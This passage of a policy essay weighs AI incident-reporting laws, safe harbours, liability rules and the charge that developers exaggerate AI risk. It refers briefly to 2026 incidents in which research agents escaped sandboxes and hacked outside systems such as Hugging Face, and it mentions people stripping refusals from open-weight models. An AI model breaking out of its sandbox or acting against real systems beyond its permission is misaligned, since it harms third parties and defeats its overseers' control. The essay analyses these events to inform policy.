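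These figures are invented, but the actual maximum fine is low enough to create this problem. Companies do have other reasons to report incidents, including the damage to their reputation if a cover-up fails and perhaps conscience. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 that outsiders might never have discovered. But the 80 incidents that Bonta cites presumably came to light largely through OpenAI's own reviews, and other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also complained that OpenAI gave too little detail about dozens of them. A company that reports incidents can therefore expect to be sued over what it discloses and criticized for not disclosing more.

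A developer can also avoid learning about incidents. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours start when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief. Neither deadline applies to a company that never searches its logs. Anthropic found the visa applications months later because it went back through old records, and that search led to the White House's order. Requiring developers to search, and having outsiders check how thoroughly they did, would remove the advantage of not looking.

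Raising the chance of discovery is probably better than raising the fine, because it discourages concealment without increasing the penalty for honest reports. SB 53 raises that chance by protecting employees who manage critical safety risks when they go to the attorney general. Embedded evaluators could also raise it, if their contracts let them report what they find. METR's investigators worried that a harsh account of what happened in July would make companies less willing to let them in, which is a good reason to require access by law.

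### Confidential reports and safe harbours

One way to encourage reporting is to keep the reports secret. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. This protects a company from journalists, customers and competitors, but not from prosecutors. California's attorney general, who enforces the reporting law, may pass the reports on to other parts of government. New York's regulator must consider sending them to the state's attorney general.

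Secrecy also limits what others can learn. California will publish only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027, and New York will follow in 2028. If a fault in one company's model is likely to exist in another's, the second company needs a description within days. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record, but an annual total provides little of that. Regulators could promptly circulate an account of the behaviour without naming the company, although in 2026 there were so few frontier developers that competitors would often guess which one it was.

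The other way is a safe harbour, which partly protects companies from penalties if they report. In November the Super Intelligence Force moved in this direction, a month after warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the Force asked federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes relief for companies that had reasonable defences but were overwhelmed by an AI attack.

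After the July hack, Hugging Face would get the relief on Geller's account, while under the other version OpenAI might get it too. Relief for victims is easy to defend, since a hacked company that fears a fine has a reason to hide the evidence that would identify the attacker. Extending it to the developer whose agents did the hacking needs more justification. Neither version would stop California from acting, because a recommendation to federal agencies does not bind a state.

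Full immunity for developers that report incidents would reward carelessness. Suppose a better sandbox costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $10 million break-in from 30% to 10%. The sandbox prevents $2 million in damage on average, so a developer will buy it if it has to compensate its victims, but not if filing a report removes all liability. A safe harbour that removes fines but keeps the duty to compensate would preserve the incentive to buy the sandbox and still give developers less to fear from reporting than they have now. The protection should also lapse for a company that carried on after a clear warning, as OpenAI did when it restarted its evaluation. Otherwise the best strategy would be to ignore alarms and report promptly afterwards.

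### The charge that developers exaggerate

Some critics think the companies' warnings are misleading governments. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the lesson of the Hugging Face breach is that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, called OpenAI's announcement "top notch propaganda". Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, wrote that if the breach requires new regulation, the government should start with a criminal investigation, a proper third-party inquiry and "sincere liability". His proposal is a fair test of motives, because a company that wants to be safe should accept rules that punish its own failures as well as rules that constrain its rivals.

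In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he believes many of the AI companies' fears are genuine. But he warns against letting OpenAI and Anthropic form a "safety cartel", since they spend enormous sums on models that cheaper ones can soon match. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for slower development "very suspicious" because the calls came as Chinese models were undercutting American prices. She thinks the companies are worried about both safety and their business.

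Elon Musk has come close to recommending what von Thun fears. He argued in July that officials without deep technical knowledge will struggle to judge whether a model should be released, whereas "all of the competitors have an incentive to keep the others honest". Competitors also have an incentive to keep newcomers out, and a small open-weight developer might have no say.

Almost everyone with enough expertise to comment on these rules has money at stake in them, including the defenders of open models. When the Treasury secretary suggested trade restrictions on Chinese AI, the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia defended open models. The Mint column notes that this position is good for their businesses.

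### What the evidence says about motives

Hugging Face detected and announced the break-in before anyone had linked it to OpenAI, and outside investigators later read the agents' messages. UK AISI, which sells no models, had to stop its own tests in July after agents acted against real systems. Both incidents show that the danger is real and not a marketing invention. But they don't answer Klonick's complaint, which is about remedies, or that of Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute. According to Common Dreams, Khlaaf wrote on X that talk of "rogue" AI obscures faulty reward functions and the limits of sandboxes.

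The pauses are better evidence of sincerity than any open letter, because a company that only wanted to frighten regulators could have done so without halting its research. But they are not conclusive, because they lasted only days or weeks, OpenAI itself estimated their cost, and some kind of pause was probably the least damaging response to a public break-in.

Insiders' warnings deserve more weight once they have left the company. Bonta and other attorneys general from both parties cited such warnings when they asked Congress to act. A former employee has usually given up pay and gains little from rules that handicap a rival, unless they still own many shares. Their complaints also tend to be about the company they left. When David Robinson left OpenAI, for example, he argued that culture matters more than rules, an argument that would not help OpenAI against a Chinese competitor.

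Even a sincere company can ask for a rule that happens to suit it, so examining the rules is more useful than judging the company's sincerity. The table compares the rules already discussed with Anthropic's draft federal bill and with restrictions on Chinese developers.

| Rule | Effect on closed American developers | Effect on open-weight developers | Use against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
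| California and New York reporting laws | Full duties and fines | The same for the largest; none for models trained with less computing than the legal minimum | Some, mostly after serious harm |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Testing, reporting and outside review, but fewer state rules | None below its size limits | Moderate, through regular outside review |
| Government shutdown capability | Manageable, since they run the servers | Probably impossible to meet for copies on other people's machines | High in an emergency |
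| Strict liability | They pay for harms they can monitor and limit | They pay for copies they cannot control | High for moderate harms |
| Restrictions on Chinese models or on chips for China | Less competition | Severe for Chinese developers | Little for faults in American models |

The charge does not fit the state laws well, because they fall hardest on the companies accused of wanting them. Anthropic's bill is a more mixed case. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind it covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion, which spares small competitors. But the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion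 of damage. That requirement would protect Anthropic from another order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. It would also have prevented the government from stopping OpenAI's research model in July unless the government could show a risk on that scale.

The charge is most convincing for the last row. OpenAI reportedly supports a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips, but the 2026 incidents don't support such a restriction, since the agents known to have attacked outside systems ran on closed American models. This doesn't prove that Chinese models are safer, because nobody knows how thoroughly their developers look for incidents. Misuse is a separate concern. Catherine Flick, an ethicist at the University of Staffordshire, points out that people can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and share it, and she thinks the harm outweighs the research value.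 The companies' commercial motives don't make that concern wrong, but it justifies rules about publishing dangerous capabilities that apply to developers in every country.

Some evidence that would help settle the matter does not exist yet. Independent testers could run open-weight and closed models on the same tasks, each with its usual safeguards. If the open models broke their restrictions far more often, stricter rules for them would be easier to justify. If the rates were similar, a company that still wanted those rules would need another argument. Lobbying records would strengthen the critics' case if they showed OpenAI and Anthropic fighting strict liability and compulsory access for evaluators while supporting limits on their rivals, and would make it much weaker if they showed the companies backing all three.
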